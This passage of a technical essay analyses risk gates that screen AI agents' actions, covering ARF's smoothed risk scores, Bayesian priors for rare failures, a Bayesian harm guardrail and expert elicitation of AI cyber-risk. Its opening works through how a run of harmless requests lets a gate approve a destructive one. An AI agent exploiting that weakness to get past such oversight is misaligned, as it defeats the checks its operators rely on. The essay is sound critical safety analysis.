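smoothed risk = 0.9 × previous smoothed risk + 0.1 × latest raw risk

Suppose an agent has been making harmless changes to a service, with a smoothed risk of 0.1, and then requests an action with a raw risk of 0.9. The smoothed risk rises to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. With the other terms at zero, the expected loss is 1.8 for approval and 2 for escalation, so the gate approves the action despite its own raw estimate of a 90% chance of failure.

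If the agent keeps making requests with a raw risk of 0.9, the gate lets the first one run, escalates the second, when the smoothed risk reaches 0.252, and doesn't deny any until the sixteenth. More generally, if a service's smoothed risk is below 0.11, the gate approves any single request from it, even one that is certain to fail, unless a policy rule or another term in the formula stops it.

ARF's developers want smoothing to keep single outliers from dominating decisions. That is sensible when the readings are noisy measurements of one slowly changing quantity, such as a server's temperature. But here each reading concerns a different request, and the gate is supposed to catch one destructive request among many harmless ones. Turning on the worst-5% option would avoid the problem for approvals, because that calculation draws failure rates directly from the Beta distribution and skips the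 running average.

Smoothing also conflicts with the developers' description of ARF's core scoring as stateless and their promise that the same inputs always produce the same decision. In the example above, the gate approves a request and then escalates an identical one. The promise holds only if the service's past scores count as inputs, and then the scoring isn't stateless.

### The printed example does not follow from the defaults

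ARF includes one sample output. It shows a risk of 0.38, an uncertainty of 0.45 and a decision to escalate. The losses can be recomputed from the defaults and the values printed with the example:

| Quantity | Printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.45 | 0.496 |
| Loss from approval | 18.2 | 4.3, plus charges for impact and variance |
| Loss from denial | 12.7 | 4.96, plus any opportunity value |
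| Loss from escalation | 11.5 | 3.8 |

The three uncertainty signals in the output are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Combining them gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.496, not 0.45. The escalation loss of 11.5 is a bigger problem, because no request could produce it under the defaults. Uncertainty can't be above 1, so this loss always lies between 2 and 6.

The approval loss could be right if its hidden term, business impact, were about 2.8 in whatever unit the engine uses, and the denial loss could be right if its hidden term, opportunity value, were about 2.6. Escalation has no hidden term, so its loss was either calculated with different constants or not calculated at all. Different constants are possible because customers can change them. But an earlier version of the API code returned a fixed mock risk score of 0.38, the same score as in the example, so the whole output may be placeholders.

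The recomputed numbers still lead to escalation, even though the corrected uncertainty raises escalation's loss to 3.98. Because of the error, a customer can't use the only complete example to check whether the engine follows its own formulas, though an error in an example doesn't prove that the engine is wrong.

Petter's slides contain a second example, an audit entry for an agent that wanted to delete a production snapshot. The risk is 0.94 and the decision is to escalate. With the default constants, the loss would be 0.48 for denial and at least 2 for escalation, so the losses alone would lead to denial, as would the README's thresholds. An uncertainty above 0.5 would explain the escalation, but the entry doesn't record the uncertainty. It gives an expected loss of 48,000, but not the unit or the action it applies to.

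### Why the risk score is not a posterior

ARF's *Glossary of Terms* describes the risk score as a "Bayesian posterior mean", and its *Core Concepts (Canonical)* page describes it as a "calibrated failure probability". Both pages also describe it as a blend of up to three estimates.

The first estimate is the posterior mean of the Beta distribution for the action's category. The second comes from a logistic regression on features such as the time of day, the user's role and the environment. The third comes from a hierarchical model that pulls each category's failure rate toward the average of all categories. ARF sets the regression's weight to the number of recorded outcomes divided by 1,000, capped at 0.6. The hierarchical model gets a weight of at most 0.3, and the Beta mean gets the remaining weight.

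An average of several models' predictions is a posterior only if each model's weight is the probability that the model is correct given the data, so a model that predicts badly loses weight. ARF's weights depend on the number of outcomes, not on how well each model predicted them. After 500 outcomes, the regression has a weight of 0.5 even if it was wrong about most of them.

The models also start from different priors for the same failure rate, and a single Bayesian update can't use both. For database changes, the Beta(1.5, 8) prior has a mean failure rate of 16%. The hierarchical model draws both of its parameters from the same distribution, so its prior mean is 50%.

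The engine then multiplies the blend by the context factor, which depends on the environment, the cost and any policy violations. With a factor of 1.5, a risk of 0.1 becomes 0.15, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.6, while a risk of 0.6 becomes 0.9, which multiplies them by 6. Bayes' rule would multiply the odds by the same amount in both cases. A risk of 0.8 would become 1.2, which isn't a valid probability, so the engine must cap the result. The environment may also count twice, because the regression already uses it.

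The score may still be useful. A weighted average of forecasts often predicts better than any one of them, and a crude adjustment for context may be better than none. But Bayes' rule doesn't justify the score, so someone has to compare it with outcomes. The ARF specification describes suitable checks, in which the engine stores its predictions with the outcomes, plots observed failure rates against predicted ones, and computes the average gap between them, but it publishes no results from these checks.

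The closest thing to a result is a line in Petter's slides, "1% predicted risk = 1% actual failure (54/54 tests)". The slides describe the 54 as pressure tests for edge cases, simultaneous requests and large amounts of data, which test whether the software works. Even 54 real actions with a predicted risk of 1% and no failures would be weak evidence for the 1%, because a true failure rate of 5% would still give a 6% chance of no failures in 54 actions.

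## How much the prior decides when failures are rare

For the most dangerous actions, a gate's record may contain no failures. A thousand harmless deletions are compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand and also with one in a million. If a failure is harmful enough, the right decision depends on which rate is true, and the prior almost entirely determines what the gate decides.

### Imaginary failures and successes

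ARF uses a Beta distribution as its prior. The distribution's two parameters, a and b, act like counts of imaginary failures and successes from before the record began, and statisticians call them pseudo-counts. *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* shows that after k failures in n trials, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The mean failure rate is then (a + k) / (a + b + n).

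Three priors serve as examples. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), all failure rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), comes from a rule designed to give consistent answers whatever scale the rate is expressed on. A designer who expects a 1% failure rate, and wants that guess to count for no more than one observation, would enter Beta(0.01, 0.99).

We now update each prior on a record of 1,000 table deletions, none of them harmful. A false approval still costs $20,000 and a review $15. We assume that the reviewer is reliable and that the gate has no classifier.

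| Prior | Posterior | Mean failure rate | Expected loss from approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1001) | 0.000998 | $19.96 | Escalate |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.5, 1000.5) | 0.000500 | $9.99 | Approve |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | Beta(0.01, 1000.99) | 0.00001 | $0.20 | Approve |

The estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, and so do the expected losses. If the gate approves all of the next thousand deletions, the expected damage is about $20,000 under the first prior and $200 under the third.

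The uniform prior adds only two imaginary trials to the 1,000 real ones, but one of them is the only failure in the combined record, so it determines the estimate. (ARF's prior for database changes, with its 1.5 imaginary failures, would give 0.15% after 1,000 clean changes.) A longer clean record lowers all three estimates but does not shrink the ratios between them. The gate would start approving deletions without review after 1,332 harmless ones under the first prior, 666 under the second and 13 under the third.

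The third designer has also assumed much more than intended, because a prior with a low pseudo-count total can still be strong. Before the first deletion, Beta(0.01, 0.99) puts 87% probability on failure rates below one in a million. Its mean is as high as 1% only because it also puts a small probability on very high rates.

### What a few failures change

A single failure removes most of the disagreement:

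| Prior | 0 failures in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 | 44 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.100% | 0.200% | 1.10% | 44.1% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.050% | 0.150% | 1.05% | 44.1% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.001% | 0.101% | 1.00% | 43.6% |

After one failure, the highest estimate is only twice the lowest, and the gate escalates under all three priors. The estimate under the third prior has risen by a factor of 101, which shows that its earlier low value had little basis in the data. After ten failures, the estimates are within 10% of one another.

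The last column uses a count from *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025), where switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior made little difference. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern with much lower rates. It calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to support a claim about fatalities with 95% confidence. With 43 fatalities, the cars would need 6.40 billion miles under one prior and 6.33 billion under the other, a difference of about 1%. With one fatality and a different claim, they would need 1.15 billion and 948 million, a difference of about 20%.

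The prior's influence depends more on the number of failures than on the number of trials. A gate that has handled a million requests can still depend on its prior for a category that has had no failures.

### Priors meant to be neutral

One response is to use an "uninformative" prior, which is meant to add as little as possible to the data. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are the usual choices, and they lead to different decisions in the deletion example.

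Statisticians disagree about whether the uniform or the Jeffreys prior is better. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) favours the uniform prior. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of methods for testing automated driving, notes that a Jeffreys prior puts relatively more weight near zero. This conflicts with the principle of indifference, under which someone who knows nothing should spread probability evenly over the possible values.

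But the uniform prior spreads probability evenly only on a linear scale. It makes a failure rate between 1% and 10% a hundred times as probable as one between 0.01% and 0.1%. An engineer who thinks in powers of ten might consider those ranges equally likely, and would find the uniform prior very pessimistic. Removing the pseudo-counts doesn't help, because Beta(0, 0) has no valid posterior until the record contains at least one failure and one success.

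*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious estimate can backfire when it goes into a later decision calculation. In the deletion example, the "rule of three" puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure at about 3/n, or 0.3%. If the gate has no reviewer and uses this limit as its probability of harm, approval has an expected cost of $60 and denial costs $50, so it denies the deletion. With the mean from any of the three priors, the expected cost of approval would be $20 or less, and the gate would approve. The loss ratio of 400 already makes the gate cautious, and using the upper limit unintentionally adds more caution.

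The same paper recommends informative priors, which include whatever people already know. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) reduces choosing a prior to asking an expert whether certain borderline priors are plausible. With 1,000 harmless deletions and a $15 review, the border is at about 0.75 imaginary failures. The designer needs only a good reason to choose a value above or below 0.75, not an exact number.

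### Borrowing failures from other cases

Real failures elsewhere could provide that reason. A reference class is a group of past cases that the designer treats as similar to the present one, and the base rate is the share of those cases that failed.

Choosing a base rate is difficult because every request belongs to many classes. Suppose an agent asks to run a deletion straight after a database migration. One in 5,000 of its database commands has done harm, but one in 200 of its deletions has. The first base rate gives an expected loss of $4 for approval, and the second gives $100. Deletions are the closer match, and deletions straight after a migration are closer still, but there may be only 30 of those, all harmless. Narrowing the class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them, and when there are too few to give a reliable rate, the estimate again depends mostly on the prior.

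In driving safety, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* accepts that knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes could reduce the amount of test driving, but finds that Bayesian statistics alone doesn't justify any reduction, so the saving has to come from the earlier evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, let an assessor use published error rates of pedestrian detectors to argue that a new classifier is not perfect, provided the assessor first argues that the task, sensors, decision threshold and operating conditions are similar. For an agent, the equivalent list would include the underlying model, tools and permissions, and a model update could invalidate the comparison.

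A hierarchical prior avoids the need to choose a single class. It treats the failure rates of several categories as draws from one shared distribution, so the estimate for a category with little data moves toward the overall average. If that average is 0.2% and the model gives it the weight of 500 trials, the prior for deletions is Beta(1, 499). After 1,000 harmless deletions, the estimated failure rate is 1/1,500, approval costs about $13, and the gate approves. With a weight of 2,000 trials, the prior is Beta(4, 1996), approval costs about $27 after the same 1,000 deletions, and the gate escalates.

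The model can estimate this weight from how much the categories differ. But when most categories have no failures, the data show little about how they differ, and the weight depends on yet another prior. Pooling also assumes that, before seeing the data, the designer has no reason to expect one category to be riskier than another. That assumption is hard to defend if the categories include both reading a file and deleting a database, because the safe record of the reads would lower the estimated risk of the deletions.

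### Conservative Bayesian inference

Software reliability researchers have a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), for systems that almost never fail. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out that a full prior distribution usually contains details that nobody has evidence for, and that these can dominate the result when there are few failures. In CBI, the assessor states only a few properties of the prior, then finds the prior with those properties that least supports the safety claim.

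Their example concerns the claim that a self-driving car has at most 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013. The assessor states a probability θ that the car meets a much stricter engineering goal, a rate 100 times lower, and a tiny minimum below which the rate can't fall. If there have been no fatalities, the worst prior has just two points. It puts probability θ on a car that only just meets the goal, and the rest on a car that only just fails the claim. The second car is the hardest unsafe car to detect, because it would produce a clean record almost as often as an acceptable one. After n miles without a fatality, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

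θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε is the goal and p is the claimed limit. To reach 95% confidence, an assessor who started with θ = 90% needs 69 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who started at 10% needs 476 million. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million.

The method is therefore conservative only given θ. It works the same way for the 1,000 harmless deletions. If the designer is 90% sure that at most one deletion in 10,000 is harmful, the worst compatible prior gives an expected loss from approval of about $3, and the gate approves. If the designer is only 10% sure, the worst case is about $24, and the gate escalates. CBI replaces a whole distribution with one number that people can discuss, but somebody still has to justify that number. (A wider study of many priors at once belongs to sensitivity analysis.)

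The details of a prior that CBI leaves out can greatly change how much testing is required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, started from the uniform prior and kept only the probabilities that it assigns to three ranges of failure rates. Under the full uniform prior, software had to complete 4,602 tasks without failure to show a 99% chance of handling its next 46 correctly. Under the worst prior with the same three probabilities, it had to complete between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they set the boundaries between the ranges. The shape of the uniform prior inside those ranges had supplied most of the apparent evidence.

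They describe the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior changes with the data, the claim and the statistical model. Their 2026 paper gives an example similar to a risk gate, in which a monitor either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor's log records one failure but not whether it was a false approval or a false denial, an assessor who uses only the total can regain confidence after enough further successes. An assessor who knows the type may never regain it, so leaving out the type makes the supposedly conservative result too optimistic. Confidence may never return because stated beliefs that set a minimum only for the total failure rate allow a prior in which an acceptable monitor almost never makes that particular mistake. Under that prior, a single instance is overwhelming evidence that the monitor is unacceptable.

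CBI calculations also usually assume that trials are independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed some doubt about this, worst-case confidence at first rose as the failure-free record grew, then fell toward zero. A very long run without failures could reflect consistently easy conditions rather than a reliable monitor. An agent that spends a month on routine maintenance could produce such a record.

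### A harm bound that depends on the prior

The same dependence appears in a more ambitious proposal. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that rejects an agent's action if the probability of harm might be too high. The guardrail compares many theories, each of which fully specifies how the observations arise and how probable harm is after each action. One theory is true, but nobody knows which. An average over the theories could miss a danger that only the true theory predicts, so the guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

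To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The main proposition is that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability among the kept theories is never lower than the true one, at any time or for any action.

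The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which does not rise on average as data arrive. Such a positive quantity has at most a δ chance of ever growing to 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This bound is greater than α, and the combined posteriors can't exceed 1, so the guardrail then always keeps the true theory. The argument doesn't require independent data, so it applies to an agent whose actions affect what it observes next.

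If δ is 5% and the true theory has a prior of 1%, α must be below 0.0005. If the prior is one in a million, α must be below 0.00000005. The guarantee still holds, but the guardrail has to keep very improbable theories, and one of them may well predict harm from almost any action. If the prior is zero, evidence can't raise the posterior above zero, no positive α satisfies the condition, and there is no bound. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the designer has to set α by hand too.

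A weaker bound in the same paper doesn't require α. It is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. With δ = 5% and a prior of 1%, this division multiplies the product by 2,000. A theory with a posterior of 10% and a harm probability of 1% would then give a bound of 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

For independent data from a fixed source, any non-zero prior on the true theory is provably enough eventually, but this can take a long time when harm is rare. Suppose a type of action never does harm, and a rival theory gives it a harm rate of 0.1%. Each harmless action multiplies the odds in favour of the true theory by only about 1.001. If the true theory started a million times less probable than its rival, it would need about 13,800 harmless actions to catch up.

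The guardrails were tested in a simulated game with ten possible actions, where a reward above a set limit caused an explosion. With a small α, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as a simple average over the theories. The true theory was drawn at random from the same uniform prior that the guardrail used, so the test shows how the method behaves only when the prior is right.

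Later work still uses a prior, but in a different way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own and favours simple theories that fit the data. A simplicity prior can give every describable theory some weight, but that weight shrinks quickly as descriptions get longer. If each extra bit halves the weight, a 20-bit theory gets about one in a million, and a realistic account of the world would need far more than 20 bits.

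In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use such a prior for an agent that considers very large losses possible and hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward falls too low. Their upper bound on the number of handovers grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the true environment's prior. For a prior of one in a million, that factor is about 14 rather than a million. This bound doesn't limit harm, but they also prove that the agent won't cause a given harmful event before a mentor does if the imagined loss is large enough. The required loss doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. No computer can run the agent exactly as defined.

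*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Scientist AI predictor that is dangerous when judged by the Bayesian posterior. The paper acknowledges that a bad prior or too little data can make the posterior wrong, and its theorems don't settle whether the posterior gives the relevant hazards adequate probability. If the prior gives a real hazard negligible probability and the data contain no example of it, a predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still let the harmful action through.

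## Getting probabilities from experts

When a gate's record contains no failures, its designer has to find other support for the prior, and often the only source is people who know the system. Structured elicitation gets them all to answer the same question and records how uncertain they are, but their answers are still guesses rather than measurements.

### From a question to a number

The organiser first defines the quantity precisely enough that somebody with complete logs could later determine the answer without having to interpret the question. For example, the organiser might ask how many of the next 10,000 requests to delete a production table after a migration will name a table that a live service still reads. "How risky are table deletions?" is too vague, because one expert may picture a test database and another a production one.

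A facilitator then gives all the experts the same background material and trains them on practice questions, mainly to show them their own overconfidence. People asked for a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer usually give one that is too narrow.

For the real questions, each expert gives quantiles instead of a single number. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the 5% quantile. An expert whose 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 2, 20 and 200 requests thinks that 20 is as likely to be too high as too low, and would be surprised by fewer than 2 or more than 200. The experts first answer privately, because people tend to shift their estimates toward the first number they hear. Then they compare answers and reasons. One of them may know, for example, that the migration tool checks for live connections. They then revise their answers, and the organiser combines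 them.

How the designer combines the experts' probabilities can determine the gate's decision. Suppose five experts put the probability of harm at 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 4%, and the gate can only approve or deny. With the loss ratio of 400 from the table-deletion example, it approves when the probability is below 0.249%. It therefore approves if the designer uses the median, 0.2%, and denies if the designer uses the mean, 0.97%, so choosing between them after seeing the answers amounts to choosing the decision. The mean is the right choice if the designer considers each expert equally likely to be right, because expected loss depends on the average probability. The median is better if the 4% came from a misunderstanding.

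### Four protocols

Four well-known protocols differ mainly in how much the experts talk and in how their answers become one.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | They see anonymous answers and reasons between rounds | Usually the median of the last round |
| IDEA | They discuss their answers between two private rounds | Usually an average with equal weights |
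| Sheffield method | They discuss their answers with a facilitator | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| Cooke's classical model | They answer separately | An average weighted by test scores |

Anonymity in a Delphi study keeps senior people from dominating, and the format works with large groups. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. A large panel reduces the influence of any one person's error, but it doesn't correct an error that most of the panel shares.

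In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They choose their own confidence level because people seem to be better at judging their confidence in a range than at producing a range for a confidence level someone else sets.

In the Sheffield method, the facilitator asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The experts can answer this without giving up their own opinions. But a single agreed distribution can hide a minority who think the risk is much higher, so the written record of the discussion matters more than in the other protocols.

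### Scoring experts on seed questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model at Delft University of Technology. It weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. A study typically has about ten. For database deletions, a seed question might be how many of the company's schema changes had to be rolled back last March.

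The first part of the score measures calibration. An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible answers to each question into four ranges. Over ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true answers in them. The analyst compares these with the actual counts by computing

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in range i, and pᵢ is the expected share. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this far from expectation, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two invented experts:

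| True answers | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.014 |

Half of the true answers fell outside Expert B's 90% ranges, which were far too narrow. The second part of the score, information, rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving huge ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. Calibration usually affects the weight much more than information does. Even if Expert B had twice Expert A's information score, A would get about 24 times B's weight.

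In 2008 Cooke and Louis Goossens published results from 45 expert panels, in which score-based weights generally did better than equal weights. The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result. He left out one question at a time, set the weights with the others, and found that score-based weights had no clear advantage on the omitted question. Cooke replied that this test is biased because leaving out a question that an expert did badly on raises that expert's weight in predicting that question.

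Abigail Colson and Cooke revisited the dispute in 2017 with 33 newer studies. They set the score-based weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Score-based weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. But the gain came from information, and equal weights were better calibrated on the held-out questions. A designer who mainly wants a range that contains the truth therefore has less reason to prefer score-based weights than the combined measure suggests.

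With only ten questions, one answer can also change an expert's score a lot. If one more true answer had landed above Expert A's 95% quantile instead of between the 5% and 50% quantiles, A's score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.30. Seed questions help only if skill on them carries over to the real question, and someone who knows how often schema changes fail may still have no idea how often an agent deletes the wrong table.

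### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for AI risk management, used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models of attacks, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. In each model, the expected yearly damage is

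attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The team divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Typical steps are getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. Each step has a probability of success that assumes the previous step succeeded. The attack fails if any step fails, so its probability of success is the product of these probabilities.

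The team first estimated a baseline without AI, using figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and news reports. These sources contain little data on failed attacks, which attackers don't publicise and victims may not notice. Each baseline model had one expert reviewer, and the team usually accepted the reviewer's corrections. But the reviewers saw finished numbers, which may have anchored them.

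To connect the baseline with AI, the researchers looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people for finding them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so a language model ranked the tasks in four ways, the researchers merged the rankings, and an expert checked some of the tasks. For each step, the researchers then asked the experts, in effect, how likely attackers would be to succeed if they had an AI that could solve every task up to a given point in the difficulty ranking.

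Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the team had to convert their results. The best agent it knew of on BountyBench had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, while the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113. The team therefore treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

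The human experts had not given estimates for task 14, so the team used the hardest of the easier tasks that the experts had assessed. The paper lists this task as rank 13 in its explanation but rank 16 in its table of tasks. If 16 is correct, the team should have selected task 3 under its own rule, and the human estimates for "current" AI describe a more capable system than the team intended.

### What nine experts answered

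The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one of the nine models, in which a small criminal group attacks small businesses with ransomware. In each of two rounds, an expert had to give 50 best guesses (ten factors with five tasks each), with ranges and reasons. To save some effort, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Between the rounds, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) led an online discussion.

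The experts' answers varied most for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the ransom, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Probabilities varied less, perhaps only because they can't exceed 100%. One expert gave a value one-third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to a factor, regardless of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as people should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This check is a weak substitute for seed questions because experts can do well on it by agreeing with the group, and the whole group could be wrong.

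The experts' reasons are more useful than the spread of their estimates. Some argued that AI would bring in few new ransomware criminals, because the main obstacle is being accepted by an established gang. One gang, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought newcomers could work alone with old published code. Many felt they could learn little from the benchmarks about whether a model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

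The final step is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. Drawing every value from the same expert preserves some of the correlation between answers, since someone who is pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about the others.

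For the human panel, the resulting mean damage was above the 75th percentile of the draws. A gate that uses expected loss would depend heavily on the draws above the mean, and therefore on the highest values that a few of the nine experts considered plausible.

### Simulated experts

For the other eight models, the team replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware model, where both groups answered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the increase in total damage that the human experts expected from AI was in some cases more than ten times what the simulated experts expected.

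The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This could be a sign of accuracy, or it could be because all five were personas of one model. They sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, although they were told in the prompt that it could solve all the easier ones too.

Two of the nine models imply that current AI makes attacks less damaging. One reason is that the simulated experts expected AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. Another comes from the way the ranges enter the calculation. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is

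(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 100 attacks, with limits of 10 and 1,000, which gives a mean of 235. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 110 but sets the limits at 50 and 200, the mean is 115. In the model, AI then halves the number of attacks, even though the best guess rose. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ones, and acknowledge that this lowered some of the totals.

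The evidence for simulated experts is better where the true answers are available. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used panels of language models to estimate results on three cybersecurity benchmarks and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the real results, which work like seed questions. But a high correlation doesn't mean the estimates are accurate. If every estimate were half the true value, the correlation would still be 1, and SaferAI's simulated experts seem to have made this kind of error with quantities. Newer models may well do better than Sonnet 4.5, and repeating the same comparison with them would cost much less than a human panel.

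### Doubts about the two benchmarks

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, although several of the modelled attacks begin with it. Murray and colleagues therefore assume that skill at hacking tasks is some indication of skill at deception. In an online discussion of the work, SaferAI's Jakub Krys said that some experts did not consider the task they were shown relevant to the step they had to estimate.

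The two benchmarks also seem to measure different things. Expert estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. The team couldn't tell whether this was because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks or only because the five tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty. Cybench's solving times are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a tedious puzzle can take a long time without being hard.

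Using both benchmarks for each factor might help, but with five levels on each, an expert would have to consider 25 combinations per factor instead of five, which would raise the number of estimates from 50 to 250.

### Asking about worms in two ways

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) used a simpler model and compared its results with answers to direct questions. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied worms that destroy or encrypt data as they spread from computer to computer. They imagined an AI that anyone could download, that had no safeguards, and that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop "elite exploits", which break into widely used software without any action by its user.

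The model has three inputs for each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. These are the probability that the class could launch such a worm, the probability that at least one member would want to, and the damage. Multiplying the first two gives the probability pᵢ of an attack by class i, and the probability of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

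Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded to the first survey, and thirteen superforecasters and four experts responded to the second. Respondents never discussed their answers with each other. They also did not estimate the damage in the model, which the two researchers set at $1 billion to $150 billion using past attacks and an insurer's scenarios. So the "expert" results combine the experts' probabilities with the researchers' range of damages.

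With these inputs, the imagined AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The researchers also asked directly for the probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. The median expert's answer was 41% with the imagined AI, about 3.5 times the answer without it. The median superforecaster's was 15%, three times the answer without it. The two approaches give fairly similar estimates of how much AI multiplies the risk.

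They agree less on the amount of damage. The median expert expected data-damaging worms to cause about $15 billion of damage in total in 2026 without better AI, and the median superforecaster expected about $10 billion. The record since 2009 contains two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, which together caused around $11 billion in damage, or less than $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti call the higher figures implausible and give more weight to the other methods.

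The answers about extreme cases help explain the gap. The median expert put the probability of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at 0.095%. That adds between $0.95 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected damage, and even the low end is about as much as the whole historical average. Yet the researchers consider about $150 billion a rough upper limit for a worm. Few people can tell a probability of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but for losses this large the difference can change the expected damage by billions of dollars.

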